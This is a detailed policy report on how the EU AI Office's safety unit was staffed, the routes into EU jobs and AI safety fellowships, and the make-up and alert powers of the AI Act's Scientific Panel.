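### Eighteen months without a head of unit

On 13 June 2024, before the safety unit opened, Table.Media (2024) relayed a report by the news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache would lead it, but he was not appointed. Tudorache was one of the two MEPs who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, and he had argued strongly for a European AI agency or office.

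The post stayed empty until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). By then, drafting of the Code of Practice had ended and the duties for general-purpose models had applied for more than four months.

Delescluse is an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. That background suits some of the work, because the head of a Commission unit has to manage staff, deal with lawyers and get decisions through a large administration, which a researcher from an AI company might find difficult. But the choice left the unit without a senior scientist in charge, so its scientific direction depended more heavily on the lead scientific adviser, a post that was vacant.

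### The search for a scientific adviser

A little over 100 days after the Office began work, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, argued that the Commission should look outside its own staff for the adviser. Their main reason was that the Office would need very skilled people to judge whether a model carried systemic risk, and would struggle to attract them without a well-qualified scientist at the top. They thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed such a scientist, especially since a suitable candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure sum at a leading AI company.

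They pointed to hiring in Britain and the United States. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety soon after it was set up. In less than three months, the UK institute had recruited people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier AI companies. They wrote that if the Commission's rules really prevented it from hiring outside scientists, the Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution.

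They offered no firm evidence that the Commission intended to promote an insider, citing only what "some people suspect". The Commission advertised the adviser post in November and December 2024. The adviser would focus on testing and evaluating models with the safety unit. A senior official at the Office told Kroet that by May 2025 the Commission had received dozens of applications but had appointed nobody.

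The Commission told Kroet that it would prefer a candidate from a European country. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, a role that would have given her a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after criticism from Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and others. An American scientist advising on cases against OpenAI or Google could have provoked the same objection.

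Alessandro Abate, the Oxford professor who took the post in summer 2026, is the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for. According to the University of Oxford, he studies stochastic systems, whose behaviour is partly random, and applies this work to autonomous machines and AI. His field is closer to the mathematics of reliable systems than to the day-to-day testing of large language models, and unlike Christiano, he did not come from a frontier company.

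The delay weakened the original case for the appointment. Petropoulos and Reddel wanted a respected scientist in place early to help choose and attract the first staff. By the time Abate arrived, the safety unit already had about 40 people.

### Testing the explanations for slow hiring

Transformer reported that the Office's 2025 job notices offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay very little tax. RegImpact's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*, an automated summary of an earlier notice for lawyers and policy officers, gives €4,100 to €8,600 a month, which is about the same. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who played a leading part in work on the Act, told Transformer that most people in Europe would regard these as good salaries. But AI specialists have better offers, and technical staff at the top companies can easily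 earn more than $1 million a year.

András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little freedom to respond. The Commission's 2026 call puts technology specialists and lawyers in the same function group, the band their pay depends on, although they face very different job markets.

Low pay must deter some engineers from working at the Office. But it is a poor explanation for the empty adviser's post, which dozens of people applied for, presumably knowing roughly what it paid. Low pay also matters less to people outside the big companies. Transformer called the salaries decent by academic standards, and much of the AI safety field works in universities and non-profits.

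The 2026 call requires applicants to be citizens of an EU country. This excludes most British and American researchers, whom the Office could invite to help draft the Code of Practice but could not normally employ. But Kroet noted that, during the Scott Morton dispute, the Commission said EU rules let it employ people from other countries under certain conditions.

Siddhi Pal, an AI policy researcher at the think tank interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with a European nationality was very small, and that the Office would have had trouble finding people even with more posts to fill. Her explanation is plausible, but the Office can recruit Europeans who have moved abroad, as it did with Brauner, Grosse-Holz and Abate, who all came from institutions in Britain.

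**National balance.** Transformer also reported that pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities had slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed rule and thought it more likely that political leaders wanted a diverse staff. The European Commission's *IT Service Officer* (2026), a notice for a job in its IT department, mentions that the Commission keeps a list of underrepresented member states, so the pressure is a little more formal than Baneth suggested, at least in some parts of the Commission. But no one has identified a candidate for the safety unit who was turned down or had to wait because of nationality, and this explanation has the least evidence.

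The evidence on procedures is much better, because the Commission's own notices show the dates. Applications for the first technology specialist posts closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. More than eight months later, on 12 December, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described that round as "currently undergoing recruitment".

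Risto Uuk, the head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. The wait makes the other problems worse, because a researcher willing to accept lower pay may still be unable to go most of a year without knowing whether there is a job. Those with the most alternatives are likely to drop out first. Some applicants also have to take tests, and an appointment can depend on the next EU budget.

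All the posts are in Brussels. Pal said that European AI experts often preferred cities with more of an AI industry, such as London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona, or went to the United States for higher pay. Baneth also thought it took time to find people with the right expertise and nationality who were willing to move to Brussels. Both may well be right, but there are no published figures on how many people turned down an offer, or why. An expert who prefers London may care more about the salary or colleagues there than about the city.

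Slow procedures are therefore the best-supported explanation for the unit's slow hiring, followed by the citizenship requirement. Pay probably has more effect on who applies than on how long the Commission takes to appoint people.

All five explanations are about filling posts, but the unit would have been fairly small even with every post filled, because the Commission created few of them. By June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 people, roughly the number planned two years earlier, and only a minority of them worked on safety.

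Kai Zenner, who has worked as Voss's head of office in the Parliament, expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*. He also said the Commission faced the same scramble for talent as the member states.

### How the UK institute grew faster

The UK's AI Security Institute competes for many of the same people and has grown much faster. It started in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. They included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Leung became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

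Transformer reported that the institute began with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office, based on figures from the Centre for Future Generations. It can pay above normal British civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The British government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, described the aim as creating "great startups within government".

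The institute had these advantages all at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. Still, it shows that a government can hire many AI specialists without matching company pay, since the institute offers far less than the seven-figure packages at frontier companies.

The size of the gap depends on which staff are counted. In December 2024 Voss wrote that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, comparing more than 150 people at the UK institute with about 30 at the Office who worked on the AI Act. Later figures of 250 people at the institute and about 40 in the safety unit give a ratio of about six to one. But many of the 250 have non-technical jobs. Since the safety unit is mostly technical, it is fairer to compare it with the institute's 90 technical staff, which gives a ratio of a little over two to one.

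The two bodies also do different work, because Britain's institute had no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce. The AI Office has to investigate companies and defend its decisions in court, so it needs lawyers and case handlers as well as researchers. Some scientists may prefer the British job for that reason, while others may prefer the Office because it can demand information and access from unwilling companies.

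At least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. That is a small number for an Office of more than 125 people, but it would matter more if both came from the safety unit. Transformer did not say where in the Office they had worked. Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from the UK institute to the AI Office.

### How many people would be enough?

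Voss called for the safety and compliance units to have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. He took the number from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which Virkkunen had promised to expand to 200. He was asking for equal ambition more than estimating the workload. In August 2026 the two units had 71 people, just over a third of that number. That autumn, according to Uuk, Voss said enforcement of the AI Act was still "not on the level" he would like.

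The think tank Pour Demain recommended a later and lower target of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Eight safety think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, AI Founders reported in September 2026.

Many of the people who describe the Office as understaffed also lobby to strengthen it. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter rules on AI. It also funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, as Transformer disclosed in its article. The Centre for Future Generations supplied the budget comparison with Britain and employed Petropoulos and Reddel. Voss had helped write the law and wanted a strong enforcer for it.

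This is a reason to be careful with their judgements, especially about how many staff the Office needs, but it casts less doubt on the basic facts. The Commission's staff numbers are close to those its critics use, and reporters at Euronews and MLex independently established that the two senior posts were empty. The Commission also has an interest in appearing well prepared, and its figure for the safety unit is the highest of the three.

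The Office plans to grow. In November 2025 it wanted 53 more staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. In July 2026 an Associated Press report on ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, put the expansion at 38 people. The European Commission's call from the same month estimates about 40 openings during 2027. The last two figures probably describe the same posts.

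These jobs depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. Meanwhile, it is turning to outside scientists and specialised AI safety firms for some of the expertise it lacks, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the safety and compliance units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027, a little over half the number Voss wanted two years earlier.

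## How does a safety specialist get a job in the EU institutions?

Outside specialists mainly join the AI Office as contract agents, whom the Commission hires for a fixed term from a central database. Their employment normally ends after six years. The Commission plans about 40 jobs for 2027, all for contract agents. More senior people can apply for temporary agent posts, national civil servants can come on secondment, and anyone who wants a permanent job has to pass a competition. Some newcomers from the safety field prepare by doing a fellowship and spending a few months at a think tank.

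### Seven ways in

| Route | Whom it suits | Length | Who chooses, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent | Early-career people and specialists | One year at first, six at most | The Commission, from a database, with tests and an interview |
| Temporary agent | Experienced specialists and managers | Often one to three years, plus one extension of up to two | The unit with the vacancy, by interview |
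| Permanent official | People who want an EU career | Indefinite | Open competition, then a vacancy |
| Seconded national expert | Public servants | Usually two to four years | The Commission, from candidates sent by governments |
| Trainee | People starting out | Three to five months | The institution that runs the traineeship |
| Assistant to an MEP | People drawn to legislation and politics | Until the MEP's term ends, at most | The MEP |
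| Paid outside expert | Researchers who want to keep their own job | As long as the task | The Commission, by appointment or contract |

Contract agents, temporary agents and officials must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, one of them thoroughly.

Applicants for **contract agent** posts register through the Contract Agents Selection Tool (CAST), under one of the job profiles in EU Careers' *Contract staff selection procedures always open for registration*. None of these profiles is for AI, so a safety researcher would probably choose information and communication technology or IT security. Applicants must renew their entry at least every six months to stay visible to recruiters, according to EU Careers' *How will candidates be selected in the Contract staff selection procedure?*.

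Registered candidates can take the test only if a department has shortlisted them. The EU's personnel selection office, EPSO, then invites them about ten days ahead. The test consists of multiple-choice reasoning questions. According to EU Careers, recruiters see only whether a candidate passed, and a pass is valid for ten years. Anyone who fails must wait at least 120 days and needs a new invitation, which is not automatic, according to the slide presentation *CAST Your Way into the EU* (2026). A general reasoning test can therefore delay a good researcher for months. Candidates who pass the test must still pass the department's own interview.

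**Temporary agents** apply for a particular post. For example, European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025) advertised a team leader's job in the compliance unit. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in EU law and policy, and at least five in product safety law. The Commission could hire a temporary agent only if no existing official or person who had passed a competition was the best fit. New temporary agents normally start at AD5, the entry grade for administrators, and can reach AD8 only in very exceptional cases. Another type of temporary contract runs for up to four years and can be extended once, by up to two years, under rules the European Commission (2013) adopted.

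The EU institutions recruit **permanent officials** from reserve lists of candidates who have passed open competitions run by EPSO. A competition in May and June 2026 was for IT administrators at grade AD7, according to the University of the Aegean. Applicants could enter only one of four fields: infrastructure, project management, clouds and networks, or data science. Data science was the closest to AI safety.

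Governments lend **seconded national experts** to the Commission and keep paying their salaries. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of Seconded National Expert* (2025), for the AI Office's innovation unit, required three years of relevant experience and at least one year with the current employer. That employer had to be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation, though the Commission could make an exception for a public agency, a university or an independent research institute. Applications had to come through a country's permanent representation, its diplomatic mission to the EU.

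The AI Office used secondment from the start. In May 2024, a head of unit at the Commission wrote to member states asking for 20 experts: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists (Charalambous, 2024). Their secondments would last one year, extendable to four. A seconded expert has a job to go back to, which makes the move less risky than a one-year contract.

About 1,900 people a year do an EU traineeship, according to the European Union. The Brussels Times reports that former trainees, contract agents and temporary agents can apply for the Junior Professionals Programme, a two-year scheme that aims to keep younger staff in the civil service.

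**Assistants and outside experts.** MEPs choose their own assistants, who are normally EU citizens and don't have to sit a central test. The job ends no later than the MEP's mandate. Kai Zenner, head of office for the MEP Axel Voss, is an assistant who became an authority on the AI Act. Outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of AI providers. They are not entitled to a staff post as a result.

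### The call that closed on 8 September 2026

The European Commission was looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Paralegals would be in function group III and the others in group IV, the highest of the four groups of contract staff. Everyone would start on a one-year contract, which the Commission could extend to six years in total. It would place people mainly in the compliance or safety unit, depending on their strengths and its own needs.

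The procedure had four steps:

1. By midday on 8 September, candidates filled in an online form. They also had to register with CAST in group III or IV.
2. The Commission stored the forms in a database, which it searches whenever a post becomes vacant.
3. It may invite the best matches to take the CAST test, to an interview, or to both.
4. Candidates must have passed CAST before the Commission can recruit them, and even then it is not obliged to offer them a job.

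The posts are spread over 2027, so someone who applied in September 2026 might wait more than a year for an interview, or never get one.

The required qualifications and experience depended on the job. A legal officer needed a master's degree in law and two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years, including hands-on work in compliance or investigations. Paralegals needed a post-secondary diploma and two years' experience. The Commission specified no degree subject or minimum experience for technology specialists, although group IV is generally for graduates. They had to consider themselves a fit for at least one of the ten specialisms, or offer a useful mix of skills.

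For an AI safety specialist, those skills include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and defences against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Commission did not say how to prove these skills. Published research or a working evaluation tool would be the obvious proof. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), leaders of AI safety organisations strongly urged job hunters to make their work public.

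Technology specialists would build and run model evaluations and join lawyers in case teams that investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. The Commission counted experience of regulation, audits or EU policy as an advantage, though few people who have spent their careers on machine learning will have any.

The first call for technology specialists opened on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024), and closed on 27 March. Euronews (2024) reported that successful applicants could expect to start that autumn at the earliest. The initial contract was for one year, and CAST was compulsory. Applicants needed a master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant field, and at least a year of technical work. Experience with model evaluations, including alignment (making models behave as intended), was only an advantage,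 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. That page gives the deadline without a year, so readers could easily mistake the call for one from early 2026.

By 2026 the Commission had split the "technology specialist" role into specialisms for particular enforcement problems, such as loss of control or model theft. Safety researchers no longer had to apply as a kind of software engineer, though the type of contract was still the same.

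### What early career advice got right

In early 2024, before the Office had hired anyone, people in the effective altruism movement were already sharing career advice about it. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supplied AI safety with staff and money. The people giving this advice expected the Office to hire about 80 to 100 newcomers, mostly through the CAST database, and urged anyone interested to apply at once.

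The Office had added roughly 80 people by June 2026, about as many as expected. Hiring began only a few weeks before the expected date of around April 2024. CAST became compulsory for the contract posts, as expected. The Commission has not published how many of its staff came by each route.

The advice was wrong about hiring speed. It predicted that the Office would have to hire extremely fast, and it raised concerns about low pay rather than slow procedures. It also suggested taking the CAST test early by applying for other Commission jobs, but this was harder than it sounded because a department has to shortlist applicants before they can take the test.

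### From the EU Tech Policy Fellowship to Talos

The safety field started training people for Brussels before the AI Office existed. Training for Good, a non-profit linked to effective altruism, launched the EU Tech Policy Fellowship in 2022. *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* limited the programme to EU citizens. Some fellows would do placements, with a stipend for up to four months. The others would get up to a month's support while they applied for policy jobs. Most stipends would be between €1,250 and €1,750 a month.

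The fellowship accepted 12 of about 300 applicants, or 4%, according to a former fellow's comment on a post by Gergő Gáspár, who was trying to start an AI safety group in Brussels. After an intensive eight-week course, many fellows did six-month internships at think tanks or civil society organisations.

The programme is now called the Talos Fellowship. According to Conrad, in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Training for Good split into Talos Network, which runs the fellowship, and Tarbell, the journalism organisation behind Transformer. Talos takes about 50 people a year. They spend eight weeks in an online reading group and a week in Brussels meeting officials and policy staff, and some then go on to a placement.

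Applicants for the Talos Fellowship write short essays, take a test of about 90 minutes, and have an automated interview and then a live one, according to EU Bubble Jobs' *Talos Network is hiring a Talos Fellow (Trainee)*. A host organisation may also interview them. Fellows who do not find a host can still take the training.

Talos placements last four to six months and Talos pays for them, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that is one of the hosts. A junior placement costs Talos about €20,000. Because Talos pays, a think tank can try out a junior researcher at little cost, and the fellow gets the policy experience that employers want.

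In a November 2025 appeal to donors, Talos Network reported that 58 of its 83 fellowship alumni since 2022, or 70%, had moved into jobs that contributed directly to AI policy and safety. It also put its network at more than 100 alumni, so the 83 may leave out the newest graduates. By 2026 there were 130 alumni, and Talos Network put the share at more than 70%. Some alumni work at the AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute or RAND Europe. Others helped to found organisations, including the KIRA Center in Berlin, whose director became a vice-chair for the Code of Practice.

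Talos has not published how many alumni joined the AI Office, so its figures cannot show what share of the safety unit came through the fellowship. They also do not show what the fellowship itself achieved, because a programme that can choose 12 people out of 300 will pick many who would have found good jobs anyway. One reader of the November appeal asked whether fellows did more to reduce the risk than whoever would otherwise have been hired, a question Talos had not listed among its uncertainties. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to answer it.

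Employers seem to value the Talos Fellowship. In an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, it came second among the programmes they recommended for building skills, after courses by the training organisation BlueDot. Talos told donors that this made it the world's second-best source of AI policy talent, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

The leaders also thought one to three years of policy experience was enough to be useful, and they had trouble finding European citizens who knew about AI. This suggests an EU citizen with a technical background can move into policy fairly quickly. But the leaders were describing jobs at safety organisations, and the Commission's hiring procedures are slower and more formal.

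Talos now also recruits people with at least ten years' experience. Its AI Policy Leaders Programme pays €5,000 a month, according to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, and the latest round closes on 6 December 2026. These senior recruits could help the Office more than another group of juniors, if they are willing to accept a contract agent's grade and a one-year contract.

### The six-year limit and the lack of technical careers

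The first technology specialists could start in autumn 2024, so the earliest will reach the six-year limit in autumn 2030. The Commission would then lose people who had seen several generations of frontier models and perhaps the Office's first court cases, just as that experience became most useful.

A contract agent who switches to a temporary contract gains little time. The Commission limits non-permanent staff to seven years' service in any 12, according to the staff union U4U, so a specialist who had used all six years as a contract agent would normally have one left. The limit covers temporary agents, contract agents like those in the 2026 call, and people working under a private service contract. Work for other EU institutions does not count. Neither does time as a seconded national expert, which the Commission excluded in 2019, according to the EU's food safety agency (EFSA, 2019).

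The case for these limits is that they leave room for people with newer skills in a field that changes every few months, and keep permanent jobs for people who have passed a competition. Contract staff can enter competitions too, including internal ones when the Commission opens them. But permanent jobs are scarce. The Commission had been hiring around 500 officials a year, compared with 1,800 temporary or contract staff, according to Union Syndicale's *Temporary staff* (2023).

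Staff unions disagree about the remedy, or at least its risks. U4U's *Temporary agents* proposes letting people spend six years as contract staff and another six as temporary staff, with regular internal competitions for permanent posts. Union Syndicale has welcomed some of the Commission's plans for temporary staff, such as a clearer grading system, but fears that wide exceptions would let managers hire favourites at whatever grade they liked. The AI Office would benefit from more freedom to keep good specialists, provided it advertised the posts and explained its choices.

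Even a specialist who gets a permanent job may have no technical career path. The competitions test general fields such as data science, and the 2025 team leader's post was for a lawyer. The lead scientific adviser has a senior technical job, but there is only one such post. An engineer who wants promotion may therefore have to become a manager or leave. In the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they did not create a series of technical posts through which those staff could be promoted.

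### Moving between regulator, think tank and company

Most contracts at the Office are temporary, so people will keep leaving. Their knowledge is most useful to the AI companies the Office regulates and the think tanks that lobby it. The Office also hires from both, so a former Google employee might have to judge a Google model, and a former think-tank researcher might favour a policy that an old employer promoted.

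The 2026 call mentions only that the posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules, which are in the EU's Staff Regulations. Before hiring someone, an institution must check whether they have personal interests that could impair their independence. Officials may not handle a matter in which they have such an interest, financial or otherwise. Seconded experts, whose employers still pay them, have their own rules on loyalty, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

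Officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials also may not, in principle, lobby their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for. Similar duties apply to contract and temporary staff.

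These rules depend heavily on the Commission's judgement. A strict ban on joining AI companies would protect the Office's confidential information, including the unredacted safety frameworks it receives. But few engineers would accept a one-year contract if it barred them from most jobs in their field for two years afterwards. The Commission can instead keep new recruits off cases about their former employers and impose conditions on departing staff. This compromise is reasonable if the Commission enforces the conditions, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

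Fellowships raise a related concern, because a donor pays the salary of someone who works on policy. Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, an American funder that supports much of the AI safety field. Talos acknowledged that government bodies and think tanks can be sensitive about this, and that some cannot accept staff paid for by a single American donor. It set out to raise €200,000 from other sources for placements in European government institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000 to the fellowship in July. The grant makes Talos less dependent on one donor, but it does not make a government placement look more neutral, because the Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the AI Act.

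## Who sits on the Scientific Panel, and what can it do?

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office access to specialists it could not employ, or who would be unlikely to accept a one-year contract. Its 60 independent experts serve part-time for two years. Most are academics, and at least 12 became known through their work at organisations that work on AI safety. The panel can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model. It cannot investigate a company itself, and the Office can close a warning without acting on it.

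### The legal basis and the call for experts

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how it works. The panel's main tasks are to warn the AI Office about systemic risks, advise it on which models carry them, and help it develop tests and benchmarks. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, but the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate.

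The Commission advertised the 60 places on 16 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and applications closed on 14 September. Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and a proven scientific impact. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, of which they had to cover at least one:

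- testing what models can do and what they tend to do
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards and companies' risk management
- misuse and other risks from deployment, including chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- cyberattacks that use AI
- protection of models against theft and leaks
- "emergent" risks, such as deception, self-replication and AI that improves itself
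- measurement of the computing power used in training

This list favoured the AI safety field, which has studied deception and self-replication for longer than most other disciplines. The regulation also mentions expertise in fundamental rights and equality, but the call included these subjects only for general-purpose models, because the rules for those models were about to apply. A specialist in biased hiring software therefore had a weaker claim to a place than someone who tests language models.

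The Commission announced its choices on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, eight and a half months after the deadline and two months before it could enforce the rules on these models.

### Nationality and gender

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the other members of the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these countries should have between one and three members on the panel, if it has suitable applicants and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. The Commission must also aim for gender balance, and when two candidates are equally qualified, it must choose the one from the underrepresented gender.

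The European Commission's published list has 49 EEA nationals among its 60 members, one more than the four-fifths that the nationality rule requires. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden). Iceland and Norway have one each and Liechtenstein has none. Of the other 11 members, two are American, two British and two Canadian. The rest come from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

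Nationality is a poor guide to where the members work. An Irish, an Italian and a Spanish member all work at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists an Egyptian and a Ukrainian who both work in Tübingen, Germany. ELLIS describes its members on the panel as "representing" their countries, but the Commission appointed all panel members in a personal capacity. The quota therefore spreads places across nationalities without requiring members to know a country's industry or regulators.

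### How many come from AI safety organisations?

The Commission has published members' biographies and declarations of interest, but it summarises their employers only by saying that most work in academia and others in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. The table below lists members best known for founding, leading or working at a non-university organisation that works mainly on the safety or governance of advanced AI. Some may have changed jobs since.

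| Organisation | Members | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, Charlotte Stix | Tests models for deceptive behaviour |
| METR | Michael Chen, Hjalmar Wijk | Tests models for dangerous capabilities |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave | Technical safety research |
| Alignment Research Center | Jacob Hilton | Theory of how to make AI behave as intended |
| Center for AI Safety | Mantas Mazeika | Safety research and advocacy |
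| AVERI | Miles Brundage | Independent auditing of AI companies |
| GovAI | Markus Anderljung | Research on AI governance |
| The Future Society | Nicolas Moës | AI policy |
| PRISM Eval | Tom David | Tests models' safeguards |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Cassidy Nelson | Policy on extreme risks |

Nelson is the borderline case, because she specialises in biosecurity and her organisation works on other dangers as well as AI. Including her brings the total to 12, a fifth of the panel.

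At least 15 members come from universities and research institutes. ELLIS names ten, including Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University and Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Cambridge names two more, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lorenzo Pacchiardi. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard held university posts when they helped to draft the Code of Practice. "Most" of the 60 members means at least 31, so at least 16 of the remaining 33 must also be academics. At most 17 of those 33 can come from other groups, such as staff of public bodies and any safety specialists missing from the table.

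Sorting members by employer understates the safety field's presence on the panel. Bengio and Ó hÉigeartaigh both count as academics here, but Bengio has led an international scientific report on AI safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has spent much of his career on extreme risks from technology.

Safety organisations supplied five of the 11 members from outside the EEA but only seven of the 49 from inside it. Ten of these 12 became known for their work at organisations in Britain or the United States. A quota based on workplace would have excluded most of them, but the quota was based on nationality, so it admitted Germans and Swedes who had built their careers abroad.

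Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code are on the panel: Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and Castets-Renard. They know what each measure was meant to achieve, which should help the Office when a company interprets one unusually. But they may be slower than a newcomer to recognise that a measure they wrote does not work.

### Ties to companies, campaigns and the Commission

The call for experts ruled out anyone employed by or under contract with an AI provider, from the date of application to the end of the term. The European Commission's regulation is looser. It can be read as excluding only ties "which could affect" a member's independence, which leaves some room for judgement about, say, a small contract for an unrelated lecture.

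Neither text excludes people who used to work for an AI company. Brundage and Hilton, for example, are former OpenAI employees. Members must instead declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, and their current investments. The regulation sets no limit on shareholdings, so the Commission has to decide case by case whether a declared interest is a problem.

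A member's employer can also have ties to AI companies. The panel members from METR and Apollo Research do not work for AI companies, but their employers need those companies' cooperation to test models before release. The declaration form covers part of this, since members use it to report commercial support for their research institution as well as for themselves. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of some of the people with the most practical experience of testing frontier models.

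The rules require panel members to be independent of AI providers, but not of campaign groups. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society co-signed an open letter in November 2026 urging EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier AI. Moës, the panel's vice-chair, has led that organisation. The regulation doesn't forbid this connection, but a company facing an alert could use it to question the panel's impartiality.

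The Commission still listed Alessandro Abate as a panel member on 5 November 2026, after he had become the Office's lead scientific adviser. If he keeps both posts, he could vote for an alert and then advise the Office on how to respond to it.

### How a qualified alert works

The qualified alert is the panel's strongest power. The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the grounds and contents of an alert, and the implementing regulation supplies most of the procedure:

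1. Members have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. They can begin work on an alert at any time, without a request from the Office.
2. They gather evidence. If at least three members want a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. If they need documents from the company, the member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, must first get the support of a third of the panel. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
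3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 when all 60 seats are filled.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, with the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
5. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures. It can ask the panel for more detail, and the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.
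6. If the Office decides to act, it informs the AI Board first, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. If it decides against acting, it closes the alert.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the Commission's power to designate a model as having systemic risk after an alert. This power could matter most for a model that took less than 10^25 operations to train but turned out to be unusually good at, for example, finding software flaws.

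Under Article 90 of the Act, which is binding, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The preamble makes alerts sound stronger, since the European Commission's *Recital 163* says they "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential information, but this requirement does not mention alerts, so it is unclear whether they would be published. The Office could therefore close an alert without the public hearing of it.

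Confidentiality complicates the vote because only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see documents that the Commission obtains from a company at the panel's request. The other 57 members would have to rely on what these three colleagues tell them or on public evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it could make a cautious academic reluctant to support an accusation against a large company.

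The number of votes required also limits what the safety field can do alone. If all 12 members from safety organisations agreed, they would still need eight others to support a request for documents and 19 others to issue an alert. But an alert with that much support would be harder to dismiss as the view of one group.

Money is another constraint. The Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative therefore work unpaid, although this is the panel's most independent work. Freelancers will find it harder to take part than people whose employers let them spend working hours on it, such as university professors and staff of well-funded non-profits.

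The Commission chooses the panel's members and can dismiss them for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. The panel recommends its chair and vice-chair, but the Commission appoints them. The AI Office runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The panel can adopt its rules of procedure only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement.

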